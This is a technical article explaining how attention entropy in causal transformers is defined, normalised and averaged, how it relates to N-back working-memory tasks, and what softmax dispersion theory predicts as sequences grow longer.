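# Attention entropy in causal transformers: how it is measured, how it changes with task difficulty, and what it can show

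## Attention, causal masking, entropy and the N-back task

Attention entropy measures how widely a transformer spreads its attention over the positions in a sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most large language models now use this neural network design. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single letters) and, at each position, computes weighted averages of information from the positions it can access. The entropy is zero when one position receives all the weight, and it rises as the weight spreads over more positions.

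Interest in attention entropy comes partly from the N-back task, a psychological memory test in which a person or model compares each new item with an earlier one. Gong and Zhang (2024) trained small transformers on this task in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They found that attention entropy rose as the task became harder, and suggested that the spreading of attention might cause the errors.

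### Queries, keys and values

Inside a transformer each token is a vector, that is, a list of numbers (512 of them in the base model of 2017). An attention head is the component that does the averaging. It multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. To work out its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j and divides by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors:

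s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

This number is the attention logit. The division keeps logits from getting too large. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the resulting large logits would make the gradients of softmax, the next step, too small for training.

Softmax turns the logits into attention weights. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials in the row:

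a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₖ exp s(i, k)

Suppose a head at the fourth position of a sequence has logits of 1, 3, 1 and 0 for positions 1 to 4. The exponentials are 2.72, 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 26.52. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.10, 0.76, 0.10 and 0.04. The weights depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all four logits would not change them. The logit for position 2 is 2 higher than the logit for position 1, so position 2 gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight.

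In the last step, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. Here the output is 0.10 v(1) + 0.76 v(2) + 0.10 v(3) + 0.04 v(4). This is a weighted average, and *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it always stays within the region that the value vectors span. Any weight on an unhelpful position therefore adds some of that position's value to the output and leaves less weight for the other positions.

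Several authors call the logit an "attention score", but Gong and Zhang use that term for the weight after softmax.

Dividing the logits by a softmax temperature τ can make a head's attention sharper or flatter without retraining. In the example above, τ = 0.5 raises the weight on position 2 from 0.76 to 0.96, and τ = 2 lowers it to 0.51. The ranking of positions by weight stays the same in both cases.

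### The causal mask

A language model learns to predict the next token, so a causal mask keeps it from using later tokens during training. Before softmax, the model sets the logit to minus infinity for every position after the current one. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get no weight. The attention weights for a sequence of four tokens then form a triangular matrix. Its last row is the example already worked out, and the other rows are made up in the same way.

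| Query position | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | masked | masked | masked |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | masked | masked |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | masked |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Row i has i unmasked entries, which sum to one. The single unmasked entry in row 1 is therefore always one, whatever the head has learned. Later rows divide the same total among more positions, so a head with no preference would give each position 50% of the weight in row 2 and about 4% in row 24.

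The dot product between two tokens' vectors does not in itself measure how far apart the tokens are. Without a position code or a mask, shuffling the input of a self-attention layer shuffles its output in the same way and changes nothing else. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. With this pattern, a fixed step along the sequence corresponds to a fixed linear transformation, and they expected this to help a head easily learn to attend by relative position, for example to the token three places back. Other models use other position codes, and the choice matters in a task where the right answer depends on distance.

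### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices and triangle of weights. The 2017 transformer's decoder (the half of the model that produces text) had six layers with eight masked heads in each, so one sequence gave 48 triangles, each with its own entropy to measure. A feed-forward network, or MLP, follows the heads. It transforms the vector at each position separately and moves no information between positions.

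The residual stream, a running vector at each position, connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in. That output stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, so the vector at one position can hold information about many earlier tokens at once.

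Elhage and colleagues also explain that a head's attention weights determine which positions information comes from, while its value matrix and output matrix, which writes the result back to the residual stream, together determine what information it copies. Attention entropy depends only on the attention weights.

### Shannon entropy

For a set of weights p(1), …, p(n) that sum to one, Shannon entropy is

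H = −Σ p(j) ln p(j)

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Because H is hard to picture, it helps to take its exponential, exp(H), which gives an effective number of positions: the number of equally weighted positions that would have the same entropy.

| Weights over four positions | H in nats | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
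| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |

Real rows fall in between. The fourth row of the matrix above has an entropy of 0.80 nats, or 2.2 effective positions. One position holds three quarters of the weight, but the small weights on the others still add considerably to the entropy. Sharpening the row with τ = 0.5 reduces the number of effective positions to 1.2, and flattening it with τ = 2 increases the number to 3.4.

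Gong and Zhang add up the row entropies of a whole matrix to get a single total. Entropy doesn't depend on which position holds which weight. Swapping the 0.76 at position 2 in row 4 with the 0.10 at position 1 would leave the entropy unchanged, but a head that needed to attend to position 2 would now put most of its weight on the wrong position.

### The N-back task

Wayne Kirchner devised the N-back task in 1958. Participants see a sequence of items, usually letters, and decide whether each one matches the item at the target position, N steps earlier. N stays fixed within a sequence, but the target moves forward with every new item, so participants must keep updating the short list of items they hold in mind.

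Here is a 2-back sequence of seven letters, b k t k r t t, with the correct answers from the third letter on:

| Position | Letter | Two back | Correct answer | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | t | b | no match | |
| 4 | k | k | match | |
| 5 | r | t | no match | |
| 6 | t | k | no match | lure: t also stood three back |
| 7 | t | r | no match | lure: t also stood one back |

A lure is an item that repeats an earlier one at the wrong distance, typically N−1 or N+1. Lures test whether someone remembers where the earlier item stood or only has a feeling of having seen it recently. Someone with only that feeling about the "t" will say "match" at positions 6 and 7. Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007), in *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*, tested 132 students on 2-back and 3-back tasks with lures at N−1. In the 3-back task, the students correctly rejected 75% of ordinary non-matches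 but only 64% of lures. They also missed more true matches when a lure had come just before.

In the same study, 3-back scores correlated only weakly (at most 0.22) with operation span, an established test in which people memorise words while checking sums, and 2-back scores did not correlate with it significantly. This small overlap is a reason for caution about calling N-back a test of working memory.

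In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) tested ChatGPT on the N-back task. They gave it sequences of 24 letters, one letter at a time, with 8 matches and 16 non-matches in each, and asked it to reply "m" for a match and "-" otherwise. Performance fell steeply between N = 1 and N = 3, as it does in people. The comparison with people seems odd because all 24 letters remain in the model's input and it doesn't have to discard any of them.

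A low score can also mean that a model is doing a different task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the earlier letter they were comparing the current one with. On 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, a small open model, named the right letter only 9% of the time, and nearly all its answers fitted 1-back instead. In ten practice rounds with feedback, it never gave two correct answers in a row. The larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was right 99% of the time. Small transformers that learn N-back from scratch avoid this doubt because they have no instructions to misread, but they have little else in common with a language model.

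### Measuring performance with d′

Accuracy is a poor yardstick for this task because non-matches are twice as common as matches. A model that says "match" on a random 5% of letters and "no match" on the rest gets 65% of its answers right without using its memory at all. Gong and colleagues therefore relied mainly on d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

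The hit rate is the share of matches that a model answers with "match", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it answers the same way. Z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give Z values of about 1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2. The random responder has a d′ of zero because both its rates are 5%. d′ measures the distance between a model's typical response to matches and its typical response to non-matches, in units of their spread. Gong and colleagues set their own threshold for when a model had reached its capacity, a d′ of about 1, and ChatGPT was near it at N = 3.

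### Two senses of interference

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compares two explanations for why a model is misled by a lure when the correct letter is still in its input. On the precision account, errors occur because attention weight spreads from the target to other positions. On the interference account, attention finds the target, but the content of other items corrupts the decision.

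At position 6 in the sequence above, the current letter is "t", the target at position 4 is "k", and the lure at position 3 is another "t". If the precision account is right, the head gives position 3 a logit close to that of position 4, so position 3 gets part of the weight and the weighted average contains enough "t" to look like a match. If the interference account is right, the head may put nearly all its weight on position 4, but traces of the earlier "t" have reached the residual stream by another route, and later layers do not separate them from the target. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this kind from pretrained models. It found that the models encode several items in entangled representations, and that correct recall depends on suppressing the irrelevant ones.

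Researchers have used the word "interference" for both ideas. Gong and Zhang saw that attention weights were more dispersed at later positions and concluded that more preceding positions cause more interference. They meant competition for attention weight, which belongs to the precision account. Xiong and colleagues use the word to mean a mixing of content.

Competition for weight raises entropy when the weight spreads across positions, but may not when the weight moves wholesale to a wrong position. Mixing of content need not change entropy at all. For example, a head at position 6 that puts 95% of its weight on the target and 1% on each of the five other positions has a row entropy of 0.28 nats, or 1.3 effective positions, and the model may still answer "match".

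## How total attention entropy is defined and normalised

Gong and Zhang describe a head's behaviour over a whole sequence with one number, the sum of its row entropies. If A is the matrix of attention weights a(i, j) for a sequence of n positions, the total entropy is

H(A) = −Σ(i = 1 to n) Σ(j = 1 to i) a(i, j) ln a(i, j)

The outer sum runs over the rows, and the inner sum runs over the i positions that query position i can attend to. For the 24-letter sequences of the N-back task, the formula has 300 terms, and the causal mask removes the other 276 entries of the 24 × 24 matrix.

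The visible weights in each row add up to one, so each row is a probability distribution. The whole matrix adds up to n, so H(A) is the sum of n separate entropies, not the entropy of one large distribution. Dividing H(A) by n gives the mean row entropy. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a study of a transformer for tabular data, that this mean is a conditional entropy, meaning the average uncertainty about which position receives attention once the query is known.

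A zero weight adds nothing to the entropy, since 0 ln 0 is taken as 0 because x ln x approaches zero as x does. In code, the logarithm of zero would still give minus infinity, so Gupta and colleagues first add 10⁻¹² to each weight, which hardly changes the result.

The base of the logarithm sets the unit of entropy, and a given attention matrix has an entropy 1.44 times as large in bits (base 2) as in nats (base e). Gong and Zhang write "log" without naming a base. *EMAformer* (2025), which presents a transformer for forecasting time series, gives the maximum entropy over seven channels as log 7 ≈ 2.81, which is the value in bits (it would be 1.95 in nats). Dividing an entropy by its maximum in the same unit cancels the base, so the normalised value is the same in either unit.

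### The largest possible total

To find the maximum for row i, read its entropy as an average: each position contributes ln(1/p), weighted by its own p. The logarithm is a concave function, so an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Hence

Σ p(j) ln(1/p(j)) ≤ ln Σ p(j) · (1/p(j)) = ln i

The two sides are equal only when all i weights equal 1/i. Adding up the maxima of all the rows gives the ceiling for the matrix:

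ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln n = ln(1 · 2 · … · n) = ln(n!)

For n = 24 this is 54.78 nats. A head reaches it by spreading its attention evenly in every row.

With a causal mask, only the last of n rows can reach an entropy of ln n, so using ln n as the maximum for every row is a common mistake. For 24 rows, this gives a maximum total of 24 ln 24 = 76.27 nats. Perfectly uniform causal attention has a total entropy of 54.78 nats, so it would score 54.78 / 76.27 = 0.72 instead of 1. A maximum of ln n for every row is correct for attention without a mask, where each query can attend to all n positions. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* gives log n as the upper end of the scale just before it introduces the causal mask. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides the mean row entropy by ln n, where n is the number of image patches, which works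 because every patch can attend to every other.

The error also depends on sequence length. Uniform causal attention would score 0.57 on 4 tokens and 0.87 on 2,048 tokens. With this denominator, a head that always attends uniformly would therefore appear to spread its attention more widely on longer prompts.

### Two ways to normalise

One correct method divides the total entropy by its maximum, giving H(A) / ln(n!). Another divides each row's entropy by that row's maximum and averages the results. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the row-by-row ratio, dividing each token's attention entropy by the logarithm of the number of positions visible to it. This ratio is undefined for row 1, where the entropy and its maximum are both zero, so the average has to start at row 2.

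The two methods can disagree. Take a matrix with three rows:

| Row | Weights | Entropy (nats) | Ceiling (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.36 |

The total entropy is 1.09 nats and the maximum is ln(3!) = 1.79 nats, so the first method gives 1.09/1.79 = 0.61. Averaging the ratios in rows 2 and 3 gives 0.68. Counting the undefined ratio in row 1 as zero and dividing by three would give 0.45 for the same head.

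The difference comes from the weight each method gives to the rows. Dividing the total by ln(n!) is the same as averaging the row ratios with a weight of ln i / ln(n!) for row i. In the example, row 3 gets 61% of the weight and row 2 gets 39%, which lowers the score because row 3 is the focused one. In a 24-letter sequence, row 24 gets 4.6 times as much weight as row 2. Compared with the plain average, which gives each of the 23 rows 4.3%, dividing by ln(n!) gives more weight to rows 11 to 24 and less to rows 2 to 10.

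For N-back, the plain average seems the better measure to compare with accuracy, because accuracy also counts each letter's answer equally. The ratio to ln(n!) is closer to what Gong and Zhang measured, which was the raw total. All their sequences had 24 letters, so every total has the same maximum, and dividing by it would rescale their graph without changing its shape.

### Length affects both raw and normalised values

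Normalising does not make entropy independent of length. Compare a head that spreads its weight over everything it can see with a head that always divides its weight equally between two positions:

| Row | Even spread: nats | Even spread: normalised | Two positions: nats | Two positions: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 3.18 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2,048 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

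The second head attends in the same way in every row, so its raw entropy is constant, but its normalised entropy falls by a factor of eleven. The first head's normalised entropy is constant while its raw entropy changes. Raw entropy, or its exponential, measures how many positions share the weight, whereas normalised entropy measures the spread relative to the widest possible one. A researcher who wants to know whether two competitors are disturbing the target should prefer the raw value, at least within a row.

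Li and colleagues saw this in real data. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 language models on mathematics problems, ranked the tokens of each response by attention entropy, and compared the lowest fifth with the highest fifth. Under every definition they tried, a given share of the attention weight was concentrated on fewer positions for low-entropy tokens. High-entropy tokens attended much farther back than low-entropy tokens when ranked by raw entropy, but slightly less far back when ranked by normalised entropy.

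Part of the reversal comes from where tokens fall in the response. A late token can attend to more positions, so its raw entropy can be higher, and more of those positions are distant. When Li and colleagues limited the raw measure to the first 512 tokens of each response, the difference in distance shrank considerably. They conclude that attention entropy measures how concentrated attention is and should not be used to measure how local it is.

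The safest comparison is between rows of the same length. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, average the entropy at each position i over many texts and all heads, then plot this average against i. All the values averaged at a given position have the same maximum, ln i. The curve may still rise with i, because entropy can grow as positions are added even if the logit gap between the target and its competitors stays constant. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compute an average entropy for each of several hundred reasoning problems and compare it with the problem's difficulty. Their formula has no term for length, so differences in problem length alone can raise or lower the score.

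### Which rows to count

The sum over all rows includes rows that have no bearing on the task. In a 3-back sequence, the first three letters have no letter three steps before them, so a head has no target to focus on. If it spread its attention evenly in those rows, they would add ln(3!) = 1.79 nats to the total. Rows without a target would add nothing in 1-back and 6.58 nats in 6-back, which is 12% of the ceiling. Total entropy could therefore increase somewhat with N even if the head attended equally sharply wherever a target exists. Leaving out the first six rows for every N would remove this effect and keep a common ceiling of 48.21 nats.

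Studies of language models often use fewer rows. *Integral Transformer* (2025) uses only the last token's row, which covers the entire sequence. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) notes that a causal model's predictions all depend on the vector at the final position. The earlier rows also matter because they affect the keys and values that the last token attends to in later layers. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) averages over all the tokens in one section of the text, such as the question, the model's reasoning or its answer.

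*Integral Transformer* compares designs in which some attention weights can be negative, so before computing entropy it subtracts the smallest weight in each row and rescales the row to sum to one. This makes the entropy computable, but the result is not directly comparable with ordinary attention entropy. Applied to the four-position row from the previous section (0.10, 0.76, 0.10 and 0.04), this procedure would lower the entropy from 0.80 to 0.51 nats. For a uniform row, the entropy would be undefined because the subtraction would make every weight zero.

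### Which positions to count

Another difficulty is that thousands of tiny weights in a long sequence can add up to a large entropy. For example, if one of 501 visible positions receives half the weight and the other 500 receive 0.001 each, the row's entropy is 3.80 nats, or 45 effective positions, even though one position has 500 times as much weight as any other.

Top-k entropy keeps only the k largest weights, rescales them to sum to one and takes the entropy of the result. Its maximum is ln k for rows with at least k positions. With k = 10, the effective number of positions in the example falls from 45 to 1.1. This shows a weakness of the method, because rescaling makes the row look almost perfectly focused even though 49% of its weight lies on discarded positions. In one check with k = 256, Li and colleagues still found a difference in concentration between their low-entropy and high-entropy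 tokens, so small weights in the tail were not the only cause of that difference.

Fixed-position entropy, another variant from the same paper, keeps only the first K visible positions (256 in that paper) and rescales their weights. Every row with at least K positions then has the same maximum entropy, ln K, which removes the direct effect of a growing context. But the first positions would be a poor choice for N-back. With K = 10 in a 3-back sequence, the target lies outside the window from row 14 onwards. A head that then put 95% of its weight on the target and spread the other 5% evenly over the first ten letters would get the highest possible entropy, as if it had no focus. In a language model, the first positions also often include an attention sink, which would dominate the rescaled weights. A window that moves with the query and covers the last K positions would still include the target.

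Researchers can also restrict the count to the items that matter for the task. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence from a series of letters, uses both approaches. It normalises each head's entropy over all visible positions, including the query's own. For its graphs of where attention falls among the letters, it rescales the weights over the letters of the current game alone. This rescaling leaves out the prompt and any reasoning text, so it can't show what share of attention reaches the letters, which the paper reports separately.

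A "position" can mean either a single token or a whole N-back item, which may take up several tokens in a language model's prompt. Gong gave each letter a line containing the letter, its answer and a line break, and added up the attention on the whole line. If a head divides all its weight equally among three tokens of the target's line, its entropy over tokens is ln 3 = 1.10 nats, while its entropy over lines is zero. Only the entropy over lines is relevant to whether the head has picked out the right item. This problem doesn't arise in small transformers trained on bare letters, since each letter is one token.

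### Averaging over heads, layers and samples

For each text, a large language model produces an attention matrix for every head in every layer. Reducing these matrices to one number involves several choices, the most important of which is whether to take the entropy before or after averaging.

Suppose one head puts all its weight on position 1 and another puts all its weight on position 2. Each has an entropy of zero, so the average of their entropies is zero. Averaging the weights first gives a row of 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. This makes attention look split, although each head attends to only one position.

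Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of the heads' average attention is at least as large as the average of their entropies. The gap between the two measures how much the heads differ in where they attend. With m heads it can be as large as ln m, or 3.47 nats for a layer of 32 heads. In row 24 of a sequence, if 24 heads each put all their attention on a different position, each head would have an entropy of 0, but their average would be a uniform row with a normalised entropy of 1.

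*EMAformer* and Li and colleagues both average the attention weights across heads before computing entropy. Gupta and colleagues, who discuss averaging over samples rather than heads, call that order incorrect because it systematically overestimates entropy. Whether it is a mistake seems to depend on what is being measured. The averaged row describes how widely a layer gathers information, and Li and colleagues use it to study the support for each token across a layer. However, a high value could mean either that the individual heads are unfocused or that they are specialised. The precision account concerns the weight within a head that goes to tokens other than the target, so it requires computing each head's entropy before averaging.

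The same goes for averaging over sequences. If a head attends two steps back in half of the trials and three steps back in the other half, every trial has an entropy of zero, but the averaged attention map has an entropy of ln 2. Gong makes the related objection that averaged maps in N-back do not show where attention went on the trials the model got wrong.

Averaging the entropies of many heads is mathematically valid, but it can hide large differences between them. Wang and colleagues found that some of the 704 heads in their model settled at an entropy of about 1 and others at about 10. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept an entropy below 10⁻⁵ throughout a text, while the entropy of others fluctuated strongly. The same head could be in one group on one text and in the other on the next, so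 a list of low-entropy heads drawn up on one dataset may not hold for another.

*Counting on Thinking* averages only over heads that attend to the task's letters, because an average over all heads would mix this attention with attention that serves other functions. It selects the heads on one part of the data and measures them on another. Otherwise, a head could be selected because of chance fluctuations in the same trials used to measure it. The paper averages first over the selected heads within a trial, then over trials, and finally over models, weighting each model equally.

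Entropy also differs between layers. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports entropies of 1.0 to 1.4 in the most focused layers of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and 2.3 to 2.8 in the most diffuse layers. Layer 1 had the highest value of all, while layers 2 and 3 were among the lowest, so entropy did not follow depth in any simple way. Heads within the diffuse layers also behaved less alike.

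The choice of layers can change a finding. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) correlates attention entropy with the accuracy of single reasoning steps in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The correlation was −0.42 in the first quarter of the layers, −0.68 in the middle half and −0.74 in the final quarter. Squaring these correlations shows that entropy accounts for 18% of the variance in accuracy in the first quarter and 55% in the final quarter.

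*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) averages entropy over positions and heads but sums it over layers, so a 32-layer model scores twice as high as a 16-layer model whose heads are equally focused. Usama and Chang average over both heads and layers, so their values stay on the same scale as the entropy of a single attention row.

### Target and lure can swap places

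Swapping two weights in a row leaves its entropy unchanged, and so does any other rearrangement, because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. This holds for every base, ceiling and value of k. (Fixed-position entropy is an exception if the rearrangement moves weight into or out of the window.)

This matters most for lures. Take the sixth letter of the 2-back sequence in the previous section, where the target was at position 4 and a lure at position 3. Here are four ways in which a head could distribute its attention over the six visible positions:

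| Pattern | Weight on target | Weight on lure | Each other position | Entropy (nats) | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on target | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mostly on lure | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Split between the two | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| Target plus even background | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.60 |

The first two patterns have the same entropy, though the second would probably lead to a false alarm. The fourth has higher entropy than the third (1.32 versus 1.09 nats), even though the target has 7.5 times as much weight as the lure in the fourth and the two have equal weight in the third. If lures cause most of the errors, errors could therefore rise as entropy falls.

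The largest weight in the row, a simpler measure of concentration, has the same limitation, since it is 0.80 for both of the first two patterns. The largest weight is always at least exp(−H), so an entropy below 0.69 nats guarantees that some position has more than half the weight, but doesn't identify that position. If the largest weight in row 24 is 0.80, the entropy can range from 0.50 nats, when the remaining 0.20 is all on one other position, to 1.13 nats, when it is spread evenly over all the others.

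The weight on the target does separate the patterns, as does the logit gap between target and lure. This gap equals ln(target weight / lure weight), because the softmax denominator cancels. It is about 2.1 for the first pattern, −2.1 for the second, zero for the third and 2.0 for the fourth. Both measures require the researcher to know the target, which is easy in N-back but often impossible in ordinary text. Researchers can calculate entropy without knowing the target, which probably explains much of its appeal.

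Gong's measure for pretrained models is of this kind. It counts the target as located when its line receives at least as much attention as each adjacent line. This separates a target from a lure at N−1 or N+1 even when the entropy is identical. However, a head can pass the test with very little weight on any of the three lines. Gong left one model, GPT-2 Large, out of this analysis because its most important heads attended to none of these lines.

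### Other measures of concentration

Several alternatives differ from Shannon entropy mainly in how they treat small weights. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* uses the Rényi entropy of order 2, −ln Σ p(j)². Squaring makes a weight of 0.001 almost disappear. Li and colleagues also count how many positions it takes to gather 50%, 70% or 90% of the attention. The row with 501 positions shows how far such measures can diverge:

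| Measure of the same row | Number of positions |
|---|---|
| Exponential of Shannon entropy | 45 |
| Exponential of Rényi entropy, order 2 | 4.0 |
| Exponential of top-10 entropy | 1.1 |
| One divided by the largest weight | 2 |
| Positions needed for 50% of the weight | 1 |
| Positions needed for 90% of the weight | 401 |

All of these figures are correct. The smaller ones describe the head's output better if the value vectors at the tail positions cancel out. If those vectors all point in the same direction, half of the output comes from them, and Shannon entropy reflects their contribution better.

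How concentrated a head's attention is also differs from how far away it attends. A head can attend only to nearby patches and still spread its weight evenly among them, so *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* reports a measure of each.

Attention entropy is easy to confuse with predictive entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. Both use the same formula, but predictive entropy is calculated over the tokens the model might produce next. Li and colleagues compared the two for 97,995 tokens and found a weak negative correlation of −0.19. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* reports that attention entropy rose during generation in every small model tested, while predictive entropy fell in some and rose in others.

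### What a paper has to report

Readers can compare entropy values between papers only if each paper reports:

- the base of the logarithm;
- the rows it includes, and whether all of them have a target;
- the number of visible positions, including the prompt, and whether a position is a token or a whole item;
- the denominator, if any, and the treatment of row 1;
- any restriction to the top k weights or to a window, with the share of attention that falls outside it;
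- the heads and layers, and how the researchers chose them;
- the order of averaging, and the point at which they took the entropy;
- the weight on the target and on the strongest lure, wherever the task defines them.

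## What softmax theory predicts about spreading attention

Softmax gives every visible position some weight, so each new position slightly reduces the weight on the others. How much the target's weight falls depends on the gap between its logit and those of the other positions.

### One target and K equal competitors

Suppose a row contains one target and K competitors, and every competitor's logit lies Δ below the target's. Only differences between logits matter, so the target's logit can be 0 and each competitor's −Δ. Their exponentials are 1 and e^−Δ, and the whole row adds up to 1 + K e^−Δ. The target's weight is therefore

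p = 1 / (1 + K e^−Δ)

The entropy is the average of ln(1/weight) over the row. For the target, ln(1/weight) is ln(1 + K e^−Δ). For a competitor it is larger by Δ, and the competitors together hold a share of 1 − p. This gives

H = ln(1 + K e^−Δ) + (1 − p)Δ

Here are the values for a gap of 3 in rows of different lengths:

| Visible positions | Competitors | Target weight | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
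|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 23 | 0.47 | 2.36 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.17 | 4.27 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.02 | 6.87 | 0.99 |

The head separates the target from each competitor equally well in all four rows, since the target always gets e³ ≈ 20 times as much weight as each competitor. Normalised entropy still rises from 0.46 in row 6 to 0.74 in row 24, because dividing by ln n corrects for the higher maximum entropy of a longer row but not for the weight that the extra competitors take from the target.

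Keeping a weight of 0.80 in row 24 would require a gap of 4.53. Each time the number of competitors doubles, the gap must grow by another ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Real competitors have different logits, and *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the formula into a bound for that case. If at least m competitors have logits no more than Δ below the target's, the target's weight is at most 1/(1 + m e^−Δ). The paper also shows that the target's weight is at least 1 − ε if its logit exceeds every competitor's by at least ln((n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). In the worst case, the gap needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the length.

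Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on finding a one-line bug in a code repository. Accuracy fell sharply as the code around the same bug grew from 5 to 10,000 lines. The bound would explain this, but more code also means more lines that look like the bug. Accuracy alone can't show whether the number of competitors or their similarity to the bug caused the drop.

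### The dispersion lemma

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* proves a more general result. Assume that every logit in a row of n positions lies between two fixed numbers, L and U, that do not depend on n. Call the difference U − L the logit spread, δ. Then at any temperature τ above zero, the weight a of every position satisfies

(1/n) e^(−δ/τ) ≤ a ≤ (1/n) e^(δ/τ)

Both bounds follow from the definition of a weight as one exponential divided by the sum of n exponentials. The numerator is at most e^(U/τ), and each term in the denominator is at least e^(L/τ), which gives the upper bound. Putting the smallest value in the numerator and the largest in the denominator gives the lower bound.

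Because δ and τ are constant, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n. No position, including the target, can keep a fixed share of the weight as the sequence grows.

The upper bound on the weights also gives a lower bound on entropy. With τ = 1, ln(1/weight) is at least ln n − δ for every position. Entropy is the attention-weighted average of ln(1/weight) over the row, so it is also at least ln n − δ. Dividing by ln n gives a normalised entropy of at least 1 − δ/ln n, which approaches 1 as n grows. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) define complete dispersion as this limit in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, and prove that softmax reaches it for any bounded sequence of logits.

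### Why a transformer's logits are bounded

The lemma would matter little if a transformer could make its logits as large as a long sequence requires. The second result in *Softmax is not Enough* excludes this for a model with a finite vocabulary. The argument follows the vectors through the layers:

1. A finite vocabulary supplies a finite set of input vectors, so all of them fit inside some bounded region.
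2. A feed-forward network is a continuous function, and it maps a closed, bounded region to another one.
3. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which can't leave the region those vectors span, however many there are.
4. After any fixed number of layers, queries and keys are therefore still bounded, and so are their dot products.

The lemma then applies to every head that can see the whole sequence. For any threshold ε, all weights fall below ε once n exceeds e^(δ/τ)/ε.

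Some models break the theorem's conditions. ALiBi, a position code that Vasylenko and colleagues use in some heads, subtracts a penalty from each logit in proportion to the key's distance from the query. The logits have no lower limit because distance has no upper limit. If a head's logits are equal apart from a penalty of 0.5 per step, the weights form a geometric series, and the current position keeps about 39% of the weight in any long row. A head can avoid dispersion by favouring nearby positions, but this only helps when the target is near.

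*Softmax is not Enough* also shows how dispersion leads to wrong answers. For example, a sequence might have one item of type A and many of type B, with A as the correct answer. Once the weight on A is too small for the number format to register, the head's output is the same as for a sequence of only B. The model then gives both sequences the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. This is a worst case because the B items all have the same value vector, so their contributions add up. Competing items with varied value vectors may partly cancel out and leave the target readable at a much lower weight.

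Dispersion in one layer does not necessarily spread to the next. Without residual connections or a causal mask, a fully dispersed layer would give every position the same vector, and later layers could only compute averages. Residual connections keep the vectors distinct, and a later layer can amplify the remaining differences.

### How soon dispersion takes hold

The paper tested for dispersion in Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google. When the model was prompted to find the largest number in a sequence, the entropy of the attention heads in its first block rose as the sequence got longer. This is raw entropy, which would rise with length even for a head that always attends uniformly.

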